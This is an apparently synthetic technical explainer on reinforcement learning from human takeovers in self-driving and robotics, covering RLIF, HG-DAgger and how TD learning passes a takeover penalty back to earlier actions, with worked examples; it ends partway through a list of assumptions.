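# Human takeovers as negative reward: how value learning assigns blame to earlier actions

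## What a takeover records and what it leaves open

Learning from takeovers is a way of training robots and self-driving cars. A person, the supervisor, watches a partly trained agent (the program that chooses the actions), takes control for one or more steps when it goes wrong, and then hands control back. Nobody has to write a formula for good driving, which is hard, and the supervisor can keep the car safe during training. But the learning algorithm has to infer from the takeovers what the agent should do differently.

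Copying the supervisor is not always the right answer. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety driver who slams on the brakes right before a collision. An agent that copies this driver learns to slam on the brakes when a collision is imminent. It would do much better to avoid such situations by changing something it did earlier, such as following too closely or ignoring a queue ahead. The paper starts from the observation that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If so, the driver's decision to step in may be more useful as training data than the braking. But that decision shows only that something had gone wrong by then. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) and two related methods, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) and Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), rely largely on value learning to identify what had gone wrong.

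### What the log contains

Control software works in discrete steps, often several per second. For each step, a log of supervised driving holds five items:

- the state, meaning what the system knows about the car and its surroundings at that moment;
- the proposed action, which the agent wants to take;
- the executed action, which the car carries out;
- the takeover flag, which is on while the supervisor has control;
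- the next state.

Here is the braking example as such a log, with invented numbers. Each step lasts half a second, and the car is approaching a stationary queue at 20 metres per second.

| Step | State | Proposed action | Executed action | Takeover flag | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 m to queue, 20 m/s | hold speed | hold speed | off | 50 m, 20 m/s |
| 2 | 50 m, 20 m/s | hold speed | hold speed | off | 40 m, 20 m/s |
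| 3 | 40 m, 20 m/s | hold speed | hold speed | off | 30 m, 20 m/s |
| 4 | 30 m, 20 m/s | hold speed | brake hard | on | 21 m, 16 m/s |
| 5 | 21 m, 16 m/s | brake gently | brake hard | on | 14 m, 12 m/s |

If the supervisor keeps braking, the car stops about 5 metres short of the queue. Braking less than half as hard from step 1 would have stopped it in the same place.

Step 4 is the takeover onset, the first step of the takeover. From there on, the proposed and executed actions differ. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), who introduced HACO in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, write the executed action as $I a_h + (1-I)a_n$, where $a_n$ is the agent's action, $a_h$ is the human's, and the flag $I$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The agent's "hold speed" at step 4 is an overridden action, meaning that the agent proposed it but the car never did it.

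The next state in row 4 (21 metres, 16 m/s) is the result of the supervisor's braking, so the data doesn't show what would have happened if the car had held its speed. A reader can guess that the car would have been 20 metres from the queue and still doing 20 m/s, but an algorithm that learns only from recorded transitions has no such row. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, the paper on PVP, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) consider getting the missing state from the environment but reject the idea, because it would mean carrying out a possibly dangerous action on purpose. A simulator that can restore a saved state could run the overridden action harmlessly, but this isn't possible on a road.

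The log also doesn't record why the supervisor took over. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends that takeover records include the trigger and the outcome, and that they distinguish the proposed actions from the executed ones. It also distinguishes a protective withdrawal, in which the supervisor just gets the robot out of danger, from a demonstration of how to recover and finish the task. The five items above don't show which of these occurred.

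### The basics of value learning

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning improves a policy using rewards, which are numbers assigned to steps, higher for better results. A designer usually writes the reward function, but in the methods covered here the rewards come from human takeovers instead.

An action can help or hurt many steps later, so its value depends on the sum of the rewards that follow it. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward received immediately. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

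Blame here means how much lower an action's value is than that of the best available alternative in the same state. At step 4 in the table, every action has a low value if emergency stops count as bad, because an emergency stop is the best option left. Those low values reflect the state, and a learner that looked only for low values would find many of them close to the takeover. At step 1, braking moderately was still available and clearly better, so "hold speed" deserves blame there even though nothing alarming happened for another second and a half.

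How does an algorithm learn action values from a log? It could wait until the end of each drive and add up the rewards. Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts its estimates after single steps instead. In the version for action values, called Q-learning, the one-step update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number. The update adds $r$ to the discounted value of the best action in $s'$, then moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that total. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 0, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The total is 4.5, which is 2.5 above the old estimate, so the new estimate is 2.25. Steering angles and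 pedal positions are continuous, so a program can't try out every $a'$. Instead, a second network that represents the policy supplies the next action, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains.

The update uses the estimated value of the next state to correct another estimate, which is called bootstrapping. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), bootstrapping methods usually learn faster and can learn while the data is still coming in. Bootstrapping is useful for takeovers because it links each step to the one after it. If the value of a state falls, later updates can lower the value of the actions that lead there.

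The algorithm stores past transitions in a replay buffer and samples from them repeatedly. *Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that these transitions come from earlier versions of the policy, which may have acted differently from the current one, so the algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning able to learn about one policy from data that another produced. Takeovers increase the mismatch because a person produced part of the data. In principle, Q-learning can handle this because its update target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the driver did next. The supervisor's braking at step 4 is therefore a usable observation of what braking does at 30 metres. This is harder in practice, and Luo and colleagues list the need to train on a mixture of the agent's and the supervisor's data among their method's limitations, although an existing algorithm handled it without modification.

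The log has no next state $s'$ for the overridden action, "hold speed" at 30 metres. A TD update needs $s'$, so it can't use row 4 to learn that holding speed there was wrong. A method for penalising the overridden action has to supply that information in some other way.

### Copying the corrections instead

The main alternative to learning values is to imitate the supervisor. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) set out the standard version in *HG-DAgger*. It builds on DAgger, an algorithm that lets the learner visit states and collects the expert's action for each one, with control passing back and forth between the two. Kelly and colleagues argued that this switching makes people drive worse because they feel a lag in the controls. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), the person decides when to take over, keeps sole control until the car is safe, and then hands it back. Only the person's actions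 during takeovers become new training examples, and supervised learning fits the policy to these and an initial set of demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave around. They began with 10,000 demonstrated actions and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain imitation, measured by collisions and departures from the road. Kelly and colleagues note that the method does not suit settings in which the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

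HG-DAgger does not use the timing of a takeover. In the table, it would keep rows 4 and 5 and discard the first three, which contain the mistake. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) makes the more general criticism that interactive imitation methods usually ignore the steps without a takeover, although a supervisor also gives feedback by not intervening.

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) argues that, in theory, a policy can mimic recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. The paper compares HG-DAgger with its own method, which also uses the timing of the takeover. It marks a preset number of steps before the takeover as bad, which is a form of window labelling. In the experiment, a human expert trained a one-tenth-scale car to take a right turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions from 223 expert samples, fewer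 than the 311 that the paper's method needed. But the HG-DAgger car wove through the corner, and its steering was about 60% jerkier. The paper attributes this to the HG-DAgger data, which consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries that the car learned to reproduce. The experiment used one small car and one corner, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, but the mechanism seems likely to wherever recovering from trouble looks different from driving well.

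### Which action was at fault?

Once the timing of a takeover counts as evidence, the learner must determine how much blame to assign to each action before the takeover at step $t$. This is a credit assignment problem.

Labelling every step with the final outcome can credit or blame the wrong actions when a person takes over partway through. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), a paper on training robot control models, considers attempts in which the agent and a person each control the robot for part of the time. If the attempt succeeds after a takeover and every step gets credit, training reinforces the mistakes that made the takeover necessary. If it fails and every step gets blamed, training penalises the person's corrections. The paper applies the final outcome only to the steps that the agent controls after the takeover. This keeps false credit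 out of the data, but it leaves the steps before the takeover with no outcome label, so it doesn't help to find the faulty one among them.

The answer depends on when the takeover happens relative to the fault. There are three cases, and the log looks much the same in all of them.

A **prompt takeover** comes at the faulty action or at the step right after it. Spencer and colleagues describe an expert watching a rally car who takes over as soon as it starts to skid off the track. Blame then belongs to the step where the takeover begins or the one before it. The exact step is still somewhat uncertain, because a supervisor normally sees what the car is doing but not what the agent is about to propose.

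A **late takeover** comes some steps after the action that prompted it. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe a robot that veers off its path while the expert waits until just before it hits a tree. The safety driver in the braking example is late in the same way. Zhu and colleagues saw such delays arise naturally when people supervised a simulated car. The expert sometimes did not react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the agent would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. In the human data that *Q-OIL* (2026) examines, takeovers tended to follow a run of steps in which progress stalled or reversed, so there may be no single faulty action to find.

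A late takeover can also put the blame on a good action. Li and colleagues warn that by the time the supervisor steps in, the agent may already be doing the right thing. If, in row 4 of the table, the agent finally proposed hard braking just as the supervisor took over, the flag would still go on, even though the overridden action would have saved the car.

In an **early takeover**, the supervisor acts before the agent makes an expected error. Suppose the car is 60 metres from a crossing and a cyclist is about to ride onto it. The agent proposes to hold its speed, which is still fine at that distance. The supervisor remembers that the agent braked late at the previous crossing and brakes now. The agent had done nothing wrong on the approach to this crossing, and it might have braked in time without the takeover. Li and colleagues expect supervisors to take control proactively when necessary,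 so a training run may well include early takeovers. We can't identify them from the log, because it doesn't contain the states the car would have reached without the takeover, and we would need those to tell whether the agent would have braked in time.

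## How a penalty at the takeover reaches earlier actions

RLIF gives a reward of −1 on the step just before a takeover and 0 on every other step. If the human takes over late, the real mistake came before the penalized step, but TD learning can often still find it, as a small example shows.

### The corridor

In an invented example called the corridor, a car enters a narrow street at state $s_0$ and chooses between fast and slow. If it chooses slow, it gets through safely and the drive ends without a takeover. If it chooses fast, it passes through $s_1$ and $s_2$ and arrives at $s_3$, where the supervisor takes over. At $s_1$ and $s_2$ the car can brake or hold its speed, but it is already going so fast that both actions lead to the next state, and it can't avoid the takeover. The step from $s_2$ to $s_3$ has a reward of −1, all other rewards are 0, nothing after $s_3$ counts, and the discount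 factor is 0.9.

We can calculate the values by working backward from the takeover. Either action at $s_2$ earns −1 and nothing afterwards, so both are worth −1. Either action at $s_1$ earns 0 and leads to a state worth −1, so both are worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. Choosing fast at $s_0$ earns 0 and leads to a state worth −0.9, so it is worth −0.81. Choosing slow at $s_0$ is worth 0.

| State | Action | Value | Best value in that state | Blame |
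| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $s_2$ | brake or hold | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | brake or hold | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| $s_0$ | fast | −0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| $s_0$ | slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two actions at $s_1$ are equally bad, as are the two at $s_2$, so the low values there don't put blame on any particular action. All the blame falls on choosing fast at $s_0$, two steps before the penalised action. Value learning assigns it there without anyone specifying that speed was the problem or how many steps back to look.

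*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses the same property to analyse hospital treatment, where a dead end is a state from which the patient will come to harm whatever the doctors do. With a reward of −1 for the bad outcome and no discounting, the best achievable value is −1 for every treatment exactly when the state is a dead end. With a discount factor of 1, $s_1$ and $s_2$ would both meet this test. The paper also interprets values between −1 and 0, taking the negative of an action's value as the lowest probability of the bad outcome still achievable after that action. If one action is worth −0.3 and the best alternative is worth −0.1, the first action's blame is the 20 percentage points of avoidable risk it adds.

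### When braking at $s_1$ still works

Suppose instead that braking at $s_1$ gets the car out safely, with value 0, while holding speed still leads to $s_2$ and is worth −0.9. The value of fast at $s_0$ then depends on what the update assumes the car will do at $s_1$.

The step that carries a value from one state back to the action before it is a backup. A best-action backup assumes that the car will choose the best action in the next state:

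$$Q(s_0,\text{fast}) = 0.9 \times \max(0,\,-0.9) = 0$$

This clears fast completely. It is as good as slow, and the blame (0.9) falls on holding speed at $s_1$.

A policy-average backup weights each action in the next state by how often the current policy chooses it. If the policy fails to brake 80% of the time,

$$Q(s_0,\text{fast}) = 0.9 \times \left[\,0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times (-0.9)\,\right] = -0.648$$

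and fast is clearly worse than slow.

Both numbers are correct. The best-action value is what fast would be worth if the car drove perfectly from $s_1$ onward, and the policy-average value is what it's worth given how the car drives now. A car that fails to brake four times out of five should enter slowly. A standard grid-world exercise shows the same difference in behaviour. An agent walks from a start to a goal beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −100 for a fall, and it moves at random 10% of the time. Q-learning, which uses the best-action backup, learns the short path along the edge and sometimes falls when a random move takes it over. Sarsa, which backs up the value of the action the agent takes next, learns a longer path away from the edge and does better during training.

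Policy-average blame on fast shrinks as the car learns to brake. If the car fails to brake with probability $p$, fast is worth $-0.81p$, so its value rises from −0.648 to −0.081 as the failure rate falls from 80% to 10%. But once the car prefers slow, it rarely reaches $s_1$, so it has to learn to brake there mostly from old transitions in the replay buffer.

The backup a deep RL algorithm uses usually depends on its action space, as *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) describes. With a short list of possible actions, the algorithm computes the maximum directly, as the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, does. With continuous controls, the policy network's action stands in for the maximum. That action is only as good as the policy, so in practice the result is closer to a policy average. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous control,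 draws the next action from the current policy, so its backup is a policy average plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Luo and colleagues train RLIF with RLPD, which builds on soft actor-critic. They also checked their idea in a small grid world using value iteration, which takes the maximum, so that check doesn't test what happens when the policy is bad at escaping.

Some methods fall in between. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) draws several candidate actions from a model of the logged behaviour and uses the one with the highest estimated value, both for acting and in the backup. With four candidates at $s_1$, each with a 20% chance of being "brake", at least one is "brake" 59% of the time, which gives "fast" a value of −0.33.

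### How far the penalty reaches

An action $k$ steps before the penalised one receives a share $\gamma^k$ of the penalty, provided that nothing in between offered a way out. This is the share that survives when the car makes ten decisions a second, in per cent:

| Discount factor per step | 1 second (10 steps) | 5 seconds (50 steps) | 20 seconds (200 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 34.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
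| 0.99 | 90.4 | 60.5 | 13.4 |
| 0.995 | 95.1 | 77.8 | 36.7 |

At 10 decisions a second, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves about 60% of the penalty after five seconds, while 0.9 leaves about 0.5%. The discount factor therefore determines whether the learner can connect a takeover with something the car did five seconds earlier. The control rate matters as much, because the discount applies at each step. At 20 decisions a second, five seconds is 100 steps, and 0.99 leaves about 37%.

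In a lookup table with exact values, even 0.5% of the penalty would be enough, because the policy only has to rank fast below slow, and −0.005 is below 0. In a neural network, the difference also has to be large enough to stand out from the errors in the estimates.

### How quickly it gets there

Each one-step update moves the penalty back by one transition. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate. One sweep updates every action in the original corridor once, using the estimates from before the sweep.

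| After sweep | Both actions at $s_2$ | Both actions at $s_1$ | Fast at $s_0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.81 |

The penalty would need 51 sweeps to reach a mistake made 50 steps before the penalised step. Realistic learning rates slow this down further. With a rate of 0.1, the value of "fast" is −0.00081 after three sweeps, a thousandth of its final value.

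The order of the updates also affects how quickly the penalty spreads. Working backward from the takeover would cover the whole corridor in one sweep, but algorithms usually sample the replay buffer in random order. Deep RL adds another delay because it usually computes the next state's value with a target network, a copy of the value network that follows the original slowly to keep training stable. On one set of simulated robot tasks, Xu and colleagues moved the copy 0.5% of the way towards the original at each update. At that rate, the copy takes about 140 updates to close half of a gap between it and the original. This delay hardly matters in their runs, which lasted two million updates, but it may matter in a short training session with a person at the controls.

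### Errors along the way

A neural network never fits its update targets exactly, and the difference between an estimate and its target is called the residual. Xu and colleagues show that, along a chain of steps without discounting, the error in an action's value is exactly the sum of the residuals from that action to the end of the chain. Training can make every residual small and still leave a large sum. If 100 steps have residuals of about 0.01 each, the total error is typically about 0.1 when the residuals are random and independent. When they all have the same sign, the total is about 1, which is as large as the takeover penalty.

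Takeover penalties are at some risk of the same-sign case because all the rewards are zero or negative. The paper's example of a same-sign residual is a network whose values come out too close to zero when all rewards are negative. This error acts like extra discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 50 steps away normally arrives at about 60% of its size, but if every estimate is 1% too close to zero, it arrives at about 36%. A lower discount factor limits how far errors can accumulate, but it also shortens the penalty's reach.

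Best-action backups add an error in the same direction. Both actions at $s_2$ are worth −1, but the network's estimates scatter around −1 and the backup uses the higher one. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the two errors are independent, the maximum averages about −0.94. With ten equally bad actions, it averages about −0.85. In states with no way out, many actions are equally bad, so part of the penalty disappears there. Double Q-learning reduces this error by choosing the action with one set of estimates and reading its value from another.

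Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured how such errors build up in a task that resembles a combination lock. The states form a line, and in each state the correct action moves the agent forward while the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. They trained one DQN with one-step updates and another with 64-step updates, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. Both networks fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step network's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all. When Xu and colleagues ran a modified version of the task, the one-step error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states.

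These chains are far longer than most gaps between a mistake and a takeover. At ten steps a second, 512 steps is nearly a minute, so the results are weak evidence against one-step learning when the supervisor reacts within five seconds. They matter more for faults that take longer to lead to a takeover, such as a poor choice of lane, and for robots with fast control loops.

### Longer returns

An update can also reach further back in one go. A multi-step return adds up $n$ logged rewards before it uses an estimate:

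$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

Here $V(s_{t+n})$ is the estimated value of the state the car reaches after $n$ steps. In the original corridor, the three-step return from $s_0$ is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × (−1) = −0.81. With a learning rate of 1, a single update therefore gives fast its correct value. The chain of estimates is also shorter, so fewer residuals accumulate.

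The drawback is that the return includes whatever the car did next in the log. Suppose braking at $s_1$ works, but the car entered fast and then failed to brake. The three-step return for fast is again −0.81, which is too low whether the correct value is computed with a best-action backup (0) or a policy average (−0.648). Part of the blame for not braking has moved back onto the decision to enter fast. Abraham and colleagues point out more generally that a good action can look bad in a multi-step return because bad logged actions followed it.

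Xu and colleagues show that, apart from errors in the final estimate, this bias equals the discounted sum of the advantages of the later logged actions in the return. An action's advantage is its value minus the policy's average value in that state. For the policy that fails to brake 80% of the time, the average value at $s_1$ is −0.72 and the value of holding speed there is −0.9, so holding speed has an advantage of −0.18. Discounting that by one step gives −0.162, the whole gap between −0.648 and −0.81. The actions at $s_2$ add nothing because they are all equally bad.

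When a person drives part of the time, the bias can also go the other way. Suppose the person enters fast in one demonstration and brakes at $s_1$. The return for fast is then 0, which is too high for a policy that brakes only one time in five.

Even rare mistakes can make learning from long returns fail. When Xu and colleagues replaced just 0.2% of the logged actions with wrong ones in their version of the combination lock, learning with 64-step returns diverged, even though 88% of the 64-step windows contained no wrong action. Their method lets a return continue through a logged action only if the action's estimated value is at least as high as that of the best sampled candidate. In the corridor with braking, the return from $s_0$ would stop at $s_1$, provided that one of the candidates was "brake" and the estimates already ranked it above holding. If the estimates did not rank braking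 higher, "fast" would still get the blame. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the value network's own ranking.

On six groups of simulated robot tasks, the method succeeded 74% of the time on average, compared with 49% for eight-step returns. About 77% of the method's returns covered a single step, and none covered more than six of the sixteen available steps.

Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step update and use the longer stretches of the log only as bounds. A return the car achieved is a lower limit on what the best driving could achieve from the same point, at least when chance plays no part. If the estimate for an earlier action is below that limit, their method raises it. A bad return doesn't justify lowering the estimate, because the car might have done better. So in the corridor with braking, if a drive entered fast and ended in a takeover, these bounds wouldn't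 lower the estimate for entering fast.

### Where the blame settles

Blame generally settles on the last decision for which the learner has learned a better alternative. In the original corridor, that is the choice of speed at $s_0$. If braking at $s_1$ works and the learner uses best-action backups, the blame settles on the failure to brake. With policy-average backups, choosing fast at $s_0$ also gets some blame until the car brakes reliably at $s_1$.

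"Knows" here means only that the estimates rank another action higher, and they can be wrong. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the car has only ever held its speed at $s_2$. Holding there is then worth −1, but the estimate for braking is still 0 because no transition has updated it. A best-action backup takes 0 as the value of $s_2$ and passes no penalty back to $s_1$. The blame stays on holding speed at $s_2$, even though braking there would not have prevented the takeover. It moves back to $s_1$ only after the car has tried braking at $s_2$ and the supervisor has taken over anyway. Since rewards are never positive, an untried action's starting estimate of 0 is the highest value any action can have. With two actions, the car soon tries the other one, but with continuous controls there is always another untried pedal position, and the learner depends on how the network extrapolates.

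A network can also undervalue an alternative that exists. If its training data includes many fast entries and no slow ones, it may give slow nearly the same low value as fast, and then fast gets almost no blame. A record of the supervisor braking successfully at $s_1$ can help because it gives the learner an example of a way out of that state, even if the agent has never found one.

Bootstrapping carries blame backward in time and never forward, because an action's value includes only the rewards from that step on. If the −1 in the corridor with braking came on the step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ instead, Fast would be worth −1, while holding speed at $s_1$ would be worth 0, the same as braking. Even if the car failed to brake on every drive, these values would give it no reason to change. TD learning can therefore trace a penalty back to an earlier mistake but can't link it to a later one, which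 is why late and early takeovers are such different problems. A neural network may still lower the values of later states that look similar to the penalised one, but it can just as easily lower the value of a good action.

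## Penalising the step before the takeover: RLIF

RLIF uses TD learning to spread blame from the agent's last action before the takeover to earlier actions. Luo and colleagues published the method in 2023 and presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that RLIF treats every takeover as a precise label. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) argue that avoiding takeovers often isn't enough to determine the task.

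### The labels

In each round of training, the current policy drives while the supervisor watches. If the supervisor takes over at step $t$, the transition from step $t-1$ to step $t$ gets a reward of −1. Every other transition gets 0, including the ones the supervisor drives. Each takeover therefore adds a single −1, whether it lasts one step or fifty. All the transitions go into a dataset that grows each round, and an off-policy algorithm retrains the policy on the full dataset. Completing the task earns no reward, so a car that never set off would also get 0, the highest possible total, if the supervisor left it alone.

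The braking log from the start of the report gets these labels:

| Step | State | Executed action | Driver | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 m to queue, 20 m/s | hold speed | agent | 0 |
| 2 | 50 m, 20 m/s | hold speed | agent | 0 |
| 3 | 40 m, 20 m/s | hold speed | agent | −1 |
| 4 | 30 m, 20 m/s | brake hard | supervisor | 0 |
| 5 | 21 m, 16 m/s | brake hard | supervisor | 0 |

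Suppose braking at 40 metres would have kept the supervisor from stepping in. As in the corridor, a best-action backup then puts all the blame on holding speed at 40 metres, while a policy-average backup also favours braking at 50 metres.

Either way, the car learns to brake sooner than the supervisor did, whereas HG-DAgger would copy the hard braking at 30 metres. But RLIF doesn't necessarily produce a gentle stop. To stop in the same place as the supervisor, a car that starts braking at 40 metres has to brake about 70% as hard as the supervisor did, and one that starts at 60 metres about 45% as hard. Both cars earn a reward of 0, unless the supervisor also takes over from cars that brake as late as 40 metres.

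Luo and colleagues use the learning algorithm RLPD, which trains several value networks instead of one and normalises their layers. This limits how far the value estimates can stray for actions outside the data. RLPD can also make many updates for each new transition, which helps the penalty spread back to earlier actions within a short supervised session. The simulated experiments used 1 to 15 updates per transition, depending on the task, and the robot experiments used 4.

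### Why the correction need not be good

Nothing in RLIF trains the policy to match the supervisor's actions. They enter the dataset as evidence of what those actions lead to.

Suppose the supervisor swerves onto the verge instead of braking and then hands back control. The agent can't steer back onto the road, so the supervisor has to take over again. The second takeover gives the agent's last action before it a reward of −1, and TD learning passes part of that penalty back to the swerve. If the dataset also contains a drive in which braking worked, braking ends up with a higher value than swerving. HG-DAgger would have trained the agent to copy the swerve.

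This protection only works if the poor correction leads to another takeover. Supervisors don't take over from themselves, so their own steps never receive a −1 directly, and a clumsy correction with no visible consequences gets the same reward as a perfect one. Luo and colleagues also give a reward of 0 to every step of any demonstrations in the dataset before training starts. Only the agent's own steps risk a penalty, so RLIF pulls the policy towards the supervisor's behaviour to some extent, even though it has no imitation term.

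### When the simulated supervisor takes over

RLIF drops the assumption that the supervisor acts well, but it needs the supervisor to choose sensibly when to act. For most of their experiments, Luo and colleagues use a simulated supervisor made of two separate parts. An expert policy $\pi^{\text{exp}}$ chooses the corrections and may be poor. A reference value function $Q^{\text{ref}}$ judges actions and may be much better, like a passenger who can't drive but knows when to be frightened. With $\pi(s)$ as the agent's proposed action in state $s$, the probability of a takeover is

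$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi^{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s)) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The supervisor usually takes over if the expert's action is better than the agent's by more than a margin $\delta$, so a larger $\delta$ makes the supervisor more tolerant. The parameter $\beta$ is the supervisor's reliability. At 0.95, a typical setting in the experiments, the supervisor takes over for 95% of the proposed actions that are bad enough and, for no reason, for 5% of the others. In practice, Luo and colleagues replaced the fixed margin with a relative one, so the supervisor usually takes over when the value of the agent's action is less than 97% of the value of the expert's.

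Despite the false alarms, acceptable proposals still rank above unacceptable ones, because their average penalty is 0.05 rather than 0.95. This depends on false alarms being equally common everywhere. If a nervous supervisor often took over at crossings for no good reason, the car would learn that crossings are bad.

The model can account for some late takeovers. $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of taking one action and then following the reference policy, which drives well. At 60 metres from the queue, holding speed for another half second lowers this value only slightly, because a good driver can easily make up for it afterwards, but at 30 metres it causes a crash. A supervisor with a moderate $\delta$ would therefore wait until 30 metres to take over, as the safety driver did. But the model can't account for a driver who was looking the other way until then, because the takeover probability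 depends only on the current state and proposal.

### The one-step shift

The simulated supervisor judges the action the agent proposes at step $t$, but the algorithm penalises the action at step $t-1$. The pseudocode and the description of the robot experiments both assign the −1 reward to the previous transition, but the paper's theoretical analysis assigns it to the current state and action.

The shift hardly matters for comparing whole policies. If the steps of a drive are numbered from 0 and takeovers begin at steps $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the drive's total discounted reward is $-\sum_i \gamma^{t_i}$ in the analysis and $-\sum_i \gamma^{t_i-1}$ in the algorithm, which is the same sum divided by $\gamma$. The only exception is a takeover at step 0, which has no previous step to penalise.

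The shift matters more for deciding which action to blame. Suppose a car is driving safely down the middle of its lane, and at step 8 the agent proposes steering into the kerb. The simulated supervisor blocks it. The analysis assigns the −1 to steering into the kerb, but the algorithm assigns it to driving straight at step 7, which was fine. The dataset contains no penalty for steering into the kerb at step 8, because the car never did it. The learner's only example from that state is the supervisor's good steering, with a reward of 0.

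The labels can also go out of date. A penalty on the action at step 7 depends on what the agent proposed at step 8, and a later version of the policy may propose something else. Suppose the agent proposed steering into the kerb on 8 of its first 10 visits, then stopped doing so and made 10 more visits without a takeover. The dataset would give driving straight at step 7 an average reward of −0.4, although the current policy would earn 0. The labelling from the analysis would put the old penalties on steering into the kerb, where they would still be correct.

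RLIF can't penalise the blocked action itself, because the log has no next state for it. The agent's last action with a complete record is the one at step $t-1$.

The mismatch is probably mild when a fault lasts for many steps. An agent that has been drifting towards the kerb for a second was also drifting at the step before the takeover, so the −1 is assigned to a step that shows the fault. The mismatch is worst when a single bad proposal follows a run of good ones, as in the kerb case. Policies that change their output smoothly from step to step should rarely produce this pattern, at least at high control rates.

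Shifting the penalty back one step makes more sense with a human supervisor, because people react to what the car has already done. But at ten steps per second, one step is not far enough, since people take longer than a tenth of a second to notice something and respond. TD learning has to pass the penalty back to the earlier actions that prompted the takeover.

Pronovost and colleagues' algorithm avoids this mismatch. The agent acts first, the supervisor then presses an emergency stop with a probability that depends on that action, and the same action gets the −1. The label matches the supervisor's judgement better, but the bad action happens before the supervisor can respond.

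### The suboptimality theorem

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. Let $V$ be a policy's expected discounted sum of the true task rewards, which the learner never sees. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy that maximises the reward derived from takeovers. Then

$$V^{*} - V^{\tilde\pi} \;\le\; \min\left\{V^{*}-V^{\text{ref}},\; V^{*}-V^{\text{exp}}\right\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

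The first term on the right is the shortfall of the reference policy or the expert, whichever is better. In the second term, $\epsilon$ is the share of states visited by the learned policy in which it chooses a different action from the expert or from the reference policy, whichever share is larger. For example, if the true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no policy can score above 100. If $\delta$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the second term is then 1 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 20.

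The proof starts by adding 1 to every reward, so a step earns 1 without a takeover and 0 with one. This doesn't change which policy is best. A proposal that is worse than the supervisor's margin allows then earns $1-\beta$ on average, and any other proposal earns $\beta$, which is larger because $\beta$ is above 0.5. A policy that stays within the margin in every state earns an average of $\beta$ at every step, which is the maximum, so a policy that maximises the total must stay within the margin in every state it reaches.

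The learned policy therefore loses at most $\delta$ per step compared with the reference policy, and only in states where the two disagree, so its average loss per step is at most $\delta\epsilon$. Adding this up over all future steps with discounting bounds the total loss by $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The same argument works for the expert, so the learned policy comes within that bound of whichever is better, the reference policy or the expert.

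Three assumptions carry the argument.

- $\beta$ has to be above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, takeovers are coin flips and every policy earns the same reward. Below 0.5, the supervisor takes over more often from good proposals than from bad ones, and the learner improves in the wrong direction.
- The supervisor must have no cause to interrupt the reference policy or the expert's own policy. This guarantees that staying within the margin everywhere is possible.
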